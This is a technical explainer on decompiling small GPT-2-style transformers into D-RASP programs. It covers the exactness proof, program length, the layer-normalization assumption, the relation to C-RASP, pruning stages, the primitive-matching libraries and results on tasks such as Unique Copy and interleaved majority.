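Since an MLP's output stays in raw coordinates, nine of the 25 selectors above have at least one unreadable side. When both query and key are the MLP's output, the matrix is the plain $Q^\top K$, with all its original difficulties. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues acknowledge that raw coordinates could remain in a finished program, for example when an MLP feeds an attention head that feeds another MLP, but they report that none of the programs they extracted had this problem.

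### Why the program is exact

The proof goes layer by layer. Its central claim is that the residual stream after any layer $l$ is a weighted sum of the program's variables so far:

$$y_i^{(l)}=\sum_{(x,p)}W_p\,\mathcal T(x)\,v_{x,p}(i)$$

For the input layer, this is $y_i=Et_i+Pp_i$. Suppose the claim holds up to layer $l-1$. Substituting the sum into both sides of a layer-$l$ head's score and multiplying out gives one term for every pair of variables, and each term is exactly one selector. The scores therefore agree, and so do the attention weights. Averaging the sum with those weights and multiplying by the head's OV matrix gives the same kind of sum, with this head added to every path. The MLP then receives the same input as in the original network, so its output is the same and enters the sum as one more variable. This proves the claim for layer $l$. After the last layer, multiplying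 every term by the unembedding matrix $U$ gives the `project` lines, which add up to the network's logits.

The complete program for a model with one layer and one head is below. Like the derivation above, it omits the network's bias terms, which the researchers' code includes.

```
 1  s_tt  = select(q=token, k=token, op=EᵀQᵀKE)
 2  s_tp  = select(q=token, k=pos,   op=EᵀQᵀKP)
 3  s_pt  = select(q=pos,   k=token, op=PᵀQᵀKE)
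 4  s_pp  = select(q=pos,   k=pos,   op=PᵀQᵀKP)
 5  a_tok = aggregate(s_tt + s_tp + s_pt + s_pp, v=token)
 6  a_pos = aggregate(s_tt + s_tp + s_pt + s_pp, v=pos)
 7  m     = element_wise_op(token, pos, a_tok, a_pos, func=MLP)
 8  out1  = project(token, op=UE)
 9  out2  = project(pos,   op=UP)
10  out3  = project(a_tok, op=UWE)
11  out4  = project(a_pos, op=UWP)
12  out5  = project(m,     op=U)
13  prediction = softmax(out1 + out2 + out3 + out4 + out5)
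```

Line 8 predicts the next token from the current token alone. Line 10 contains the token-basis table of the OV matrix. In a model trained to output the most frequent token, pruning leaves only lines 5, 10 and 13, and removes all the selectors from line 5.

The theorem applies to any network of this type, whatever its weights. Even a network with random weights can be rewritten as a 13-line program of the same form, with tables full of noise. So the program's existence is not evidence that training produced a simple algorithm. Whether it did depends on how much of the program researchers can delete and whether the remaining tables are simple.

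### How long the program gets

Thirteen lines is manageable, but the number rises quickly with depth. Suppose $v$ variables enter a layer with $H$ heads. Each head needs $v^2$ selectors and $v$ aggregates, so attention takes $H(v^2+v)$ lines and leaves $v(1+H)$ variables. The MLP adds one line and one variable. At the end there is one `project` line per variable, a line for a bias and a line for the prediction. (The rule gives 14 for the program above, which has no bias line.)

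A one-layer transformer with four heads starts with two variables. The heads add $4\times(4+2)=24$ lines and bring the number of variables to 10. The MLP adds one line and one variable, and the 11 projections and two final lines bring the total to 38 lines.

The figure that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues report for this model is 56, because they count a version in which each MLP has been split into separate functions, one for each input variable. After the same 24 lines, the MLP adds 10 lines and 10 variables instead of one of each. That makes 34 lines and 20 variables, and $34+20+2=56$. The same rule gives these totals for deeper models with four heads per layer:

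| Layers | Lines, MLPs whole | Lines, MLPs split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 56 |
| 2 | 612 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 13,606 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 331,700 | 16,201,616 |

The theorem covers only the first of these two columns, because many functions can't be split into a sum of single-input functions. For instance, $\max(0,a+b)$ is 2 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and 0 for the other three combinations of 1 and −1. No sum of a function of $a$ and a function of $b$ has those four values. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues therefore train new single-input MLPs to imitate the original, and have to check that the program still matches the model.

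The program grows exponentially with depth because every head in a layer makes a new copy of every variable that reaches it. With four heads and whole MLPs, each layer multiplies the number of variables by about five. The number of selectors depends on pairs of variables, so it grows about 25-fold per layer, or about 100-fold with split MLPs. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the rule with whole MLPs gives about $1.7\times10^{26}$ lines. Even for their own small models, the researchers never write out the full program, but prune large groups of lines first and expand only what is left.

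The rule does not contain the width of the residual stream, $d$. A wider model has larger matrices $E$, $Q$ and $K$, but multiplying them together sums over the $d$ coordinates, so the table $E^\top Q^\top KE$ is the same size at any width. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually needed a formula for every coordinate, so their size depended on the width, and each formula described a coordinate with no clear meaning. In one comparison by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, a model of width 256 trained to find the most frequent token and a model of width 16 trained to find the more common of two bits yield essentially the same program.

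### The assumption about layer normalization

The derivation so far has ignored layer normalization, which GPT-2-style models apply before every head, every MLP and the unembedding. For a vector $x$ with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, it computes

$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sigma(x)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication, and so is scaling by $\gamma$, while $\beta$ adds only a constant. The one real obstacle is the division by $\sigma(x)$, because it changes with the input. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues assume that a constant can replace it with a negligible effect on the model's behaviour. Linearized layer norm is then the matrix

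$$L=\operatorname{diag}(\gamma')\left(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)$$

plus $\beta$, where $\gamma'$ is a constant vector and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. $Q$ becomes $QL$, $K$ becomes $KL$, and the rest of the construction goes through unchanged. The theorem requires the replacement to be exact, while in practice the researchers accept an approximate one.

Without the assumption, the pieces of the stream no longer contribute independently. Suppose the token part of a vector has length 3 and the position part has length 4, at right angles to it. The whole vector has length 5, so after normalization the token part is 0.6 of the total length. Where the position part is close to zero, the same token part is nearly 1.0 of the total. No fixed token table could be right in both places. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) points out that this uncertainty multiplies along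 a path. If the scale can vary by 20% at each step, the strength of a three-step path could be up to 73% higher than its nominal value.

Without the assumption, a D-RASP program would still exist, because the language allows any function as a per-position operation, including layer normalization itself. But every selector would have to read the normalized stream in its raw coordinates through the original $Q^\top K$, so the program would just be the transformer in a different notation. The assumption provides the token and position tables.

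Huang, Bakalova and colleagues base the assumption on *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), in which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed the varying scale from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced $\sigma(x)$ with its average, one normalization layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement to let it adapt. The table compares the resulting models with models fine-tuned for the same number of steps with normalization intact. Loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token on OpenWebText, the text used for fine-tuning.

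| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Loss, normalization kept | Loss, constant scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

These increases correspond to a 1.5% to 7% rise in perplexity. But on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, because it was extremely overconfident on a tiny number of sequences. The median loss barely changed. The other altered models were also overconfident, but less so.

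Baroni and colleagues also measured the error from treating the scale as constant in a model that hasn't been retrained. In the original GPT-2 Small, they estimated each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the scale held fixed, as one would when reading a `project` line. They compared this estimate with the effect of removing the head's output and recomputing the scale. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect in the original model and zero in the retrained one.

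Later work makes the removal look easier. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, used a single gate to fade out all the layers together. Their fully altered GPT-2 XL had a slightly higher loss on OpenWebText (2.531), but its loss on The Pile did not rise sharply (2.650). They also explain why the last normalization layer, just before the unembedding, is the hardest to remove. Without that layer, doubling the final vector doubles every logit instead of having no effect, and this lowers the loss whenever the right token already has the highest logit. Training therefore keeps inflating the vectors unless an extra penalty holds their size near a target. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalization layers from a GPT-2-sized model and raised its loss by only 0.0087, though this model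 also used a variant of softmax that can give positions exactly zero attention.

These experiments show that language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters can learn to work without the varying scale, but they don't show that an ordinary trained model already can. Baroni and colleagues found that removing all the normalization layers at once, rather than one by one, damaged the model irreparably. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position is nearly ten times as long as those at other positions, so no single constant works for all of them. Fine-tuning brought its length down to a level similar to the others. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues set a harder test because they want to explain the model as it was trained, so they leave its weights unchanged and fit only the constants. Among their small models, the assumption that constants can replace the varying scale usually holds for those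 that length-generalize and fails for the rest.

### Why absolute positions

The translation is for GPT-2-style models, which add a learned vector for each absolute position. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The product of $Q^\top$ and $K$ then includes a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, so the translation would need a separate token-to-token table for each distance instead of a single table.

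Huang, Bakalova and colleagues chose absolute positions mainly because the theory linking RASP programs to length generalization is best developed for them. They add that much interpretability research already uses GPT-2, and that their setting includes models with no position encoding, for which $P$ is zero. Many of the programs they extracted never use `pos`.

### What D-RASP can express: C-RASP

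That theory mostly uses a different dialect, C-RASP, whose programs do little besides counting. As *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) defines it, the basic operation counts the positions up to the current one where some condition holds:

$$C(i)=\#[j\le i]\;P(j)$$

A program can add and compare such counts, combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and then count the positions where the new condition holds. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) proves that C-RASP recognizes exactly the same sets of strings as a formal logic with counting.

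*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) gives balanced brackets as an example. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and has zero positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. The string "())(" meets the first condition, with two of each, but fails the second because its first three characters contain two closing brackets and only one opening one.

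Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that a fragment of D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP, although D-RASP looks far more powerful because its variables hold real numbers. Programs in the fragment don't use `pos`, they round the results of `aggregate` and per-position operations to a fixed number of bits, and their matrix entries are all either $-\infty$ or the logarithm of a positive rational number.

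The logarithms are there because softmax exponentiates the scores. Suppose a head gives each "a" a score of $\log 2$ and each "b" a score of 0. The total weight on the "a"s is then

$$\frac{2\,\#a}{2\,\#a+\#b}$$

and this is at least one half exactly when $2\,\#a\ge\#b$, a comparison that C-RASP can make. Since rounding leaves only finitely many possible values, a C-RASP program can work out the head's result through a finite list of comparisons like this one.

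In the other direction, a D-RASP program can test whether $2\,\#a-\#b\ge0$ by writing 2 at every "a" and −1 at every "b", averaging with uniform attention and checking the sign. Rounding down matters because the average over a long string could be a tiny negative number, which rounding to the nearest value might turn into zero.

The proof assumes that every attention weight is rational, but the condition on the matrix entries guarantees this only when the variables being compared are one-hot. If a per-position operation first halved one of these variables, a score of $\log2$ would become $\log\sqrt2$, and the head would test whether $\sqrt2\,\#a\ge\#b$, which C-RASP can't express. The correspondence therefore seems to need a separate condition that the attention weights are rational.

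With that condition, known results about C-RASP carry over to the fragment. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that C-RASP can define only properties of counts that can be expressed with linear inequalities and remainders. For example, C-RASP can't test whether the square of one count is at least another count. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues mention that C-RASP also can't express the language of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Recognizing this language requires finding the most recent symbol that isn't a 2, and totals don't show which symbol came last.

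Yang and colleagues prove that transformers without position encodings, with values rounded everywhere except inside attention, match C-RASP exactly at each depth, and that each additional level of nested counting makes new tasks possible. They tested this on recognizing strings made of a set number of alternating blocks of "a"s and "b"s. The theory predicts that one layer can handle three blocks but not four, and two layers can handle four but not five. In their experiments, one-layer models scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four, while two-layer models scored 100% on four and 51% on five.

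The fragment excludes positions, so the correspondence doesn't cover some of the most important programs, such as the induction-head program for copying a string, which has to find the previous position. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) defines an extended C-RASP that can restrict a count to positions with a given relation to the current one, such as the one just before it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues observe that when their extracted programs use positions, the tables are often local, as in this example, or periodic. These are the two patterns assumed in earlier theory of length generalization.

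## How learned matrices are matched to a library of primitives

The exact translation produces a program with far too many lines, and its tables are still full of learned decimals. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues shorten the program by pruning it, then try to replace each remaining operation with a primitive from a library they wrote by hand. They check each change by running the whole program and counting how often it still gives the model's answers. The test inputs have lengths up to 150, three times the maximum training length.

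### Pruning in three stages

The researchers give every connection in the network a trainable mask. By the end of training, each mask is either on, which leaves the connection working normally, or off, which replaces it with a learned constant. Training minimizes the objective given earlier, which is the KL divergence from the original model plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each connection kept. Roughly, when $\lambda = 0.01$, a connection stays only if removing it would raise the divergence by more than 0.01 nats.

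Stage 1 works on whole components. Each head's query, key and value inputs can separately read the tokens, the positions and the output of every head and MLP in earlier layers. Counted this way, a model with four layers of four heads has 532 connections, while its full program has 16,201,616 lines. Stage 1 also fits the constants for linearized layer norm. A model is dropped if no run reaches a match accuracy of 70%. The penalty for keeping a connection can be negative, which rewards keeping it, so a model that fails even then probably needs its original layer norm.

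Stage 2 splits the remaining connections by path. Suppose the output layer still reads a second-layer head, which reads both a first-layer head and a first-layer MLP. The connection from the second-layer head to the output is split into one connection for each route the information could have taken, such as token → first head → second head, or token → first head → MLP → second head. Each route gets its own mask. Training stops after 500 consecutive steps with no undecided masks, or after 5,000 steps in total.

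Stage 3 prunes the attention scores. If a head's query still reads two variables and its key reads two, the score is a sum of four products, and each becomes a separate `select` line with its own mask. The researchers also add a key-only term for each key variable, because a head may favour certain keys whatever the query is. The score is then

$$a_{ij}=\sum_r \theta_r\,q_r(i)^\top k_r(j)+\sum_u \theta_u\,b_u^\top k_u(j)$$

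where the $\theta$s are masks, $q_r$ and $k_r$ are the query and key parts of product $r$, and $b_u$ is a learned constant vector that takes the place of a query. One mask applies to every pair of positions in the sequence, so pruning can't keep a product for some positions and drop it for others.

A program searches for good values of the penalty separately in each stage. It measures the model's accuracy with all attention and MLPs removed, divides the range between that accuracy and a perfect match into ten bands, and looks for a penalty that produces an accuracy in each band. If a penalty of 0.001 gives too high an accuracy and 0.1 too low, it tries their geometric mean, 0.01. If all the runs so far fall on one side of a band, it changes the penalty by a factor of five. It usually reaches its run limit before it has filled every band. A handful of the best runs, spread along the Pareto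 frontier, go on to stage 2, and the best of those go on to stage 3.

### Splitting the MLPs

An MLP that takes several variables as input is hard to describe, because its effect can depend on any combination of them. At the start of stage 2, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues therefore try to split each such MLP into the single-input MLPs described earlier. They train these so that the model's final outputs stay the same, and pruning can then remove any of them without changing the others. They report that splitting usually lowers match accuracy only slightly. When accuracy drops too much, they keep the MLP whole and look for a primitive that takes several inputs.

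### The MLP library

After pruning, the researchers try to match the MLPs, starting from the first layer. The library contains these functions:

| Primitive | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | Returns the input unchanged | (¼, ½, ¼) → (¼, ½, ¼) |
| Sharpen | $x_i^n/\sum_j x_j^n$, with $n$ = 2, 3 or 5 | With $n=2$: (¼, ½, ¼) → (0.17, 0.67, 0.17) |
| Harden | 1 at the largest entry, 0 elsewhere | (¼, ½, ¼) → (0, 1, 0) |
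| Balance | For the shares $x_0$ and $x_1$ of two symbols: $\max(x_1-x_0,0)^n$, $\max(x_0-x_1,0)^n$, and 1 minus both, with $n$ = 0.5, 0.05 or 0.01 | With $n=0.01$, shares of 0.5 and 0.3 → (0, 0.98, 0.02) |
| Is-pure | 1 for any entry above a threshold between 0.7 and 0.95, plus an extra entry that is 1 if there is none | With threshold 0.9: (0.97, 0.03) → (1, 0, 0) |
| Keep | Returns one of several inputs and ignores the rest | ("o", "r") → "o" |
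| Cartesian product | One entry for each combination of the inputs' entries: the smallest of the entries combined, rescaled so that all add up to 1 | ("o", "r") → 1 for the pair "o, r" |

The first five take a single input and the last two take several. The researchers try balance only when the alphabet, apart from special tokens, consists of 0 and 1. When $n$ is small, balance works as a test of whether there are more 1s, more 0s or equal numbers of each.

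An MLP's output consists of $d$ raw coordinates, while a primitive's output has readable ones, such as one per token. To connect them, the researchers collect the MLP's outputs at 20,000 positions as the columns of a matrix $v$. They leave out positions where the output has a gradient of zero. They compute the primitive's outputs at the same positions as the columns of $w$, and find the matrix that best turns one into the other:

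$$C=v\,w^{+}$$

Here $w^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $w$, which gives the least-squares solution. If the columns of $w$ are one-hot, each column of $C$ is an average of MLP outputs. For example, suppose the primitive gives (1, 0) at two positions, where the MLP gives (2, 0) and (4, 0), and (0, 1) at a third position, where the MLP gives (1, 3). The columns of $C$ are then (3, 0) and (1, 3).

From then on, the program uses $w$ in place of $v$, and $C$ becomes part of the next matrix, so a line `project(v, A)` turns into `project(w, AC)`. If $w$ has one entry per token, $AC$ is a table over pairs of tokens and no longer uses the raw coordinates.

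The search favors no-op because a linear operation makes the program simpler. If no-op gives a match accuracy above 92%, the search accepts it without trying anything else. Otherwise, the search tries every candidate, adds one percentage point to no-op's match accuracy, and picks the candidate with the highest result. If none reaches 90%, the MLP stays unmatched. Any later MLP that depends on its output also stays unmatched, because the meaning of that later MLP's inputs is no longer known.

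A "no-op" match shows that the nonlinear part of the MLP hardly matters for the answers. Despite the name, the MLP can still have an effect, because $C$ is a free matrix with a number for every pair of input and output coordinates, and can represent any linear function. Whatever the MLP has learned moves into the next table, which still needs explaining.

### When no MLP primitive fits

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues interpret an unmatched MLP through its effect on the rest of the program. They run sample inputs through the MLP and trace its output along the path that remains after pruning. If the path ends at the logits, they list the inputs that most raise or lower the logit of a given token. If it ends in an attention score, they group the queries into clusters and show which keys score highest for each cluster. A person then has to work out the pattern from these results.

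They contrast this with the logit lens, a common shortcut that multiplies a component's output directly by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. If the MLP affects the answer only through a later head, its output must first pass through that head's OV matrix. The logit lens skips this step, so it shows a side effect that may be unrelated to the MLP's role.

The finished program puts everything from the MLP to the end of the path into a single operation. Suppose the MLP computes $f(x)$ and the next line multiplies this by a matrix $A$ to get logits. The researchers define a new function, $g(x)=A\,f(x)$, so that

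$$A\,f(x)=I\,g(x)$$

and the program now has a per-position operation $g$ followed by an identity matrix. They do the same for a `select` line.

The rewriting would produce this identity even if $A$ were random noise, so it isn't evidence that the network learned an identity matrix. The full listing of the program for sorting numbers ends with `project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))`, where the identity comes from this rewriting and all the difficulty is hidden in the operation that produces `new_a1`. The program for copying strings without repeated tokens (Unique Copy) contains the line `project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out), ...)`, where the search fitted the identity to a learned matrix. The two lines look nearly the same, so a reader has to check whether the input comes from an unmatched MLP to tell them apart.

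### The matrix library

The library for `select` and `project` matrices is below. In the labels, `k` is the key, `q` is the query, and `inp` and `out` are the input and output of a `project` line. The formulas use $i$ for the row, $j$ for the column and $m$ for the number of columns.

| Primitive and label | Entry in row $i$, column $j$ | Effect | Where the search tries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, `uniform selection` | 0 | Equal attention, or no effect on the logits | Everywhere |
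| Diagonal, `k==q` or `inp==out` | 1 if $i=j$ | Matches like with like | `select` and `project` matrices |
| $r$-th diagonal, `k==q-r` | 1 if $i=j+r$ | Attends $r$ places back | `select` matrices, $r$ = 1 or 2 |
| Every $r$-th | 1 if $i$ and $j$ are both multiples of $r$ | Links every $r$-th query to every $r$-th key | `select` matrices, $r$ = 2 or 3 |
| To BOS, SEP or EOS | 1 if column $j$ is that token | Attends to a special token, or predicts it | BOS and SEP in all `select` lines; EOS in key-only `select` lines and all `project` lines |
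| "Decreasing", `k is first` | $j/m$ as printed | Favours high-numbered keys | All `select` lines |
| "Increasing", `k is last` | $(m-j+1)/m$ as printed | Favours low-numbered keys | All `select` lines |

BOS marks the beginning of the sequence, SEP separates the question from the answer, and EOS marks the end. Key-only `select` lines and the output bias use vectors instead of matrices, so the diagonals and the periodic pattern don't apply to them.

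The names of the last two primitives contradict their formulas. The value $j/m$ rises with $j$, yet the paper calls it "decreasing" and labels it `k is first`. Evidence from the extracted programs supports the formulas. In one program for counting from one number to another, a selector labelled `k is last` makes the separator attend to the smallest number, which matches the formula $(m-j+1)/m$ but is the opposite of what the label suggests.

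The researchers multiply all the matrices by 10,000 before using them, so softmax puts almost all its weight on the highest score. Even the two ramps select a single key, because with 154 tokens their neighbouring columns differ by about 65, which is enough for the highest-scoring token in the input to receive all the attention.

The scaling has some basis, since trained networks often have large scores too. But it prevents softmax from dividing its weight between options that are close but unequal. If a stored variable is 51% one token and 49% another, the diagonal gives them scores 200 apart, and softmax gives the second almost no weight. In a `project` line, the scaling also means that a bias of ordinary size matters only when the scaled entries are equal.

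### Special tokens

The separator, a special token, often needs a different rule from ordinary tokens. When the rows of a matrix stand for tokens, the search chooses one primitive for the rows of ordinary tokens and another for those of special tokens. The program lists them as `op` and `special_op`. With ten candidates for a `select` matrix, there are 100 possible pairs.

The second head in the Unique Copy program shows why this helps. Its line is `select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q), special_op=(k==BOS))`, where `a1` holds the token before each position. For ordinary tokens, this is the matching step of an induction head. The separator has no earlier copy to match, and the model has to output the first token of the string there. That token comes right after BOS, so the head selects the position where `a1` is BOS.

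The same program sets the special rows of its `project` matrix to zero. After the last token of the copy, the head attends to the separator, because the separator followed that token in the input. The zeros prevent the separator from affecting the logits, so the output bias, which favours EOS, determines the prediction.

### The search

The search replaces matrices one at a time, starting from the lowest layer, so it tests each matrix in a program whose earlier layers already contain their replacements. For a `select` matrix, it tries the candidates in this order: zeros, to BOS, to SEP, diagonal, one place back, two places back, every second, every third, decreasing, and increasing. For a `project` matrix, it tries only zeros, to EOS, and diagonal.

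The matching procedure accepts the first candidate, or pair of candidates, that keeps match accuracy above 0.95 times the pruned program's. If the pruned program matches the model on 92% of inputs, the threshold is 87.4%. This test is looser than the one for MLPs, which uses fixed thresholds of 90% and 92%. A program can therefore fall below the 90% that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues require of a faithful program. In a model trained on three interleaved majority tasks, match accuracy fell from 92% after pruning to 80% in the finished program.

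If no candidate passes, the matrix stays, and the researchers make it easier to read by training all the unmatched matrices together. They start with a penalty that pushes the entries towards zero:

$$\ell+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}|$$

Then they switch to one that pushes them towards whole numbers:

$$\ell+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}-\operatorname{round}(A_{ij})|$$

If this works well, a row such as (0.3, 41.7, −0.2) becomes (0, 42, 0). Training runs for up to 2,000 steps. If match accuracy drops below 0.91 times the pruned program's, the researchers stop training and go back to the last version above that limit. They then round all the entries if accuracy allows.

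In both formulas, $\ell$ is the loss on the original task, so this training rewards correct answers rather than agreement with the model. These are mostly the same, because the models that reach this stage are nearly always right. But where the model makes mistakes, training moves the program away from it, and only the accuracy limit restricts this divergence. The tables in a finished program are therefore altered versions of what the network learned, and small entries missing from them may have had a function in the original.

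### From raw weights to "k == q-1"

The Unique Copy model has a width of 64 and two layers with one head each. The first head's $Q$, $K$ and QK matrices are therefore all 64 × 64. The QK matrix has 4,096 entries, in coordinates that have no fixed meaning.

The exact translation turns this matrix into four tables. The one that compares positions with positions is

$$A=P^\top (QL)^\top (KL)\,P$$

where $L$ is the matrix for linearized layer norm. The longest example has 303 positions (150 numbers, their copy and three special tokens), so the table has 303 × 303 = 91,809 entries. Pruning removes the other three tables, and the head now chooses where to attend purely by position.

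The table's structure is already visible at this point. Another version was made without the library, only by pushing the entries towards zero and whole numbers. Its values range from roughly −300 to 200, and the large ones lie along a line just below the diagonal.

The search begins with a matrix of zeros, which would make each position store an average of all the tokens so far instead of the previous token. The second head would then have nothing precise to match. A diagonal matrix would make each position store its own token, so the second head would find an earlier copy of the current token and output the same token again. Both matrices must have failed the accuracy test, because they come before `k==q-1` in the list and the search stops at the first primitive that passes. That primitive is `k==q-1`, the matrix one place below the diagonal, so the rest of the list is not tried.

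The resulting matrix has the value 10,000 in 302 entries and zero everywhere else. It replaces 91,809 learned numbers with the rule "attend to the previous position". The search also matched the program's other two matrices, so only the output bias still consists of learned numbers.

Match accuracy for the whole program rose slightly, from 92% after pruning to 94% with primitives, and task accuracy rose from 93% to 100%. The 94% and 100% figures are not quite consistent. The original model gets at least 99% of inputs right at every length tested, so a program that is always right should agree with it at least 99% of the time. The two measures were almost certainly not computed on the same inputs in the same way.

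### How the search shapes the result

Because the search accepts the first candidate that passes, the order of the list can decide between primitives that work equally well. For example, EOS comes last in every input, so no scored position can attend to it. The attention rule "to EOS" therefore has exactly the same effect as zeros, and the program will always show zeros because they come first in the list. This is harmless, but the search can also choose zeros when a later primitive fits better. If a matrix affects the answer on only 4% of inputs, zeros could pass the test, and the program would leave out whatever the matrix did.

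All the matrices share one accuracy limit, and replacements in the lower layers use up the allowed drop first. Suppose the pruned program matches the model on 96% of inputs, which puts the limit at 91.2%. If the first replacement lowers match accuracy to 91.5%, all later replacements together can lower it by only another 0.3 percentage points. A matrix in the last layer could then stay unmatched even though the same primitive would have passed if the search had started from the top layer.

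Changing one matrix at a time can also fail when two selectors work together, as in the earlier example where one gave a score of 3 to copies of the current token and the other gave −3 to the current position. If the search replaces the first with a diagonal of 10,000s, an earlier copy still scores 3 more than the current position. But when there is no earlier copy, the current position scores 9,997 and every other position scores 0, so the current position gets all the attention, whereas the learned scores would have spread it equally. If the answers depend on such cases, the replacement fails even though the learned matrix was a scaled identity.

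The researchers found that the search did not always replace matrices that look like primitives. In a program for copying strings backwards, it replaced only one of several such matrices. They suggest that the model's treatment of special tokens was too specific for any primitive in the library to match.

The library is also limited to what its designers thought to include. They left shifted diagonals out of the `project` candidates, reasoning that vocabulary tokens have no natural order. But in the counting task the tokens are numbers, and the most important `project` matrix maps each number to the next one, a simple pattern that the search can't match. Likewise, the "every third" matrix links only positions that are multiples of three, and the library has no primitive for "same remainder when divided by three". An unmatched matrix is therefore only weak evidence that the network does something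 complicated.

A match for a `select` or `project` matrix is better evidence, because the primitives have no adjustable numbers that could be tuned to hide a poor fit. But the library depends on the tasks. Balance is plainly designed for comparing 0s with 1s, and the researchers suggest adding new primitives after inspecting MLPs that didn't match. The number of matches therefore depends partly on how much effort people have put into a set of tasks.

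Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also trained ten copies of the same model from different random starting points for each task, which gives some idea of how stable the matching is. For finding the most frequent token, pruning left seven different sets of connections across the ten models, but all ten ended up with the same program. For sorting, pruning left the same connections in all ten models, but there were two versions of the finished program.

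## Which primitives fit, and which models resist

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tested this procedure on small GPT-2-style transformers with one, two or four layers, each trained from scratch on a single task. Eleven of the tasks are algorithmic, such as sorting and copying. The other 17 are formal languages, where the model reads a valid string and lists the symbols that may come next at every position.

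The researchers trained the models on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. Training inputs started at random positions, so that training also adjusted the vectors for positions beyond 50. A model counts as length-generalizing if it gets at least 90% of inputs right at lengths 101 to 150. For each task, the researchers kept the model that generalized best, and for some tasks they also kept models with other architectures or training settings. Decompilation succeeds if pruning yields a program with a match accuracy of at least 90%.

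| Best model for each task | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Length-generalizes | 8 | 14 |
| Length-generalizes and decompiles | 8 | 9 |
| Does not length-generalize | 3 | 3 |
| Does not length-generalize but decompiles | 0 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks without a length-generalizing model are addition, copying strings with repeated tokens, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even).

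Most of the extracted programs depend on one or two central operations. The table lists these operations for seven programs and shows whether the search found a primitive for them or left the learned numbers in place.

| Task | Central operation | Matched? | Match accuracy, pruned → finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Frequent (1 layer) | Average all tokens, then pass the shares to the logits | Yes | 98% → 99% |
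| Interleaved majority (4 layers) | Attend to every third position | Yes | 97% → 97% |
| Unique Copy | Attend to the previous position, then match tokens | Yes | 92% → 94% |
| Even number of "a"s | Attend to BOS, then compare positions | Attention only | 100% → 100% |
| Count (1 layer) | Map each number to the next | No | 90% → 92% |
| Sort | Attend to the next larger number | No | 95% → 90% |
| Brackets up to four deep | Average all tokens, then apply a threshold | Attention only | 100% → 99% |

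### Majority tasks

The Most Frequent program described earlier needs only uniform attention and an identity matrix. A four-layer model yielded the same program, which matched the model on 100% of inputs.

Interleaved majority needs attention that depends on position. The input interleaves three strings of bits, and the model must output the more common bit of each. For example, the strings 110, 001 and 011 become 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1, and the correct output is 1 0 1. Counting from the first bit, the separator is at position 10. The first answer depends on positions 1, 4 and 7, the second on 2, 5 and 8, and the third on 3, 6 and 9.

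In the program from a four-layer model, one periodic primitive makes all three selections. An MLP then picks the more common bit. After the third answer, the periodic pattern also reaches the separator, which causes the MLP to end the output.

The printed definition of this primitive links two positions only if both are multiples of three. The program can't be using that matrix, because two of the three answers would then come from all the strings mixed together, and the program gets 97% of inputs right. The matrix must link positions with the same remainder when divided by three, which is also the attention pattern that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues display. So the library seems to include this rule.

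A two-layer model trained on the same task produced a much messier program of about 20 lines, compared with seven for the four-layer model, so a deeper network doesn't necessarily contain a longer algorithm. One of the two-layer model's heads averages the tokens at every third position. Another averages all positions except the current one, and its effect on the logits has the opposite sign and half the strength, which the researchers interpret as a correction.

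### Copying and the induction head

The Unique Copy program is the induction head from earlier. Here is what it does when it copies the string 7 2 5:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | 7 | 2 | 5 | SEP | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Stored by the first head | BOS | BOS | 7 | 2 | 5 | SEP | 7 | 2 |
| Second head attends to | | | | | 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
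| Retrieved tokens | | | | | BOS, 7 | 2 | 5 | SEP |
| Output | | | | | 7 | 2 | 5 | EOS |

Position 1 has no previous token, so the first head can attend only to position 1 itself and stores BOS there.

At position 6, the current token is 7. The first head stored a 7 at position 3, so the second head retrieves the token at position 3, which is 2. At position 7, the second head retrieves the 5 in the same way.

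The separate rules for special tokens handle the two ends of the copy. At the separator, the second head retrieves half a BOS and half a 7 because two positions have BOS stored. BOS adds nothing to the logits, so 7 has the highest logit.

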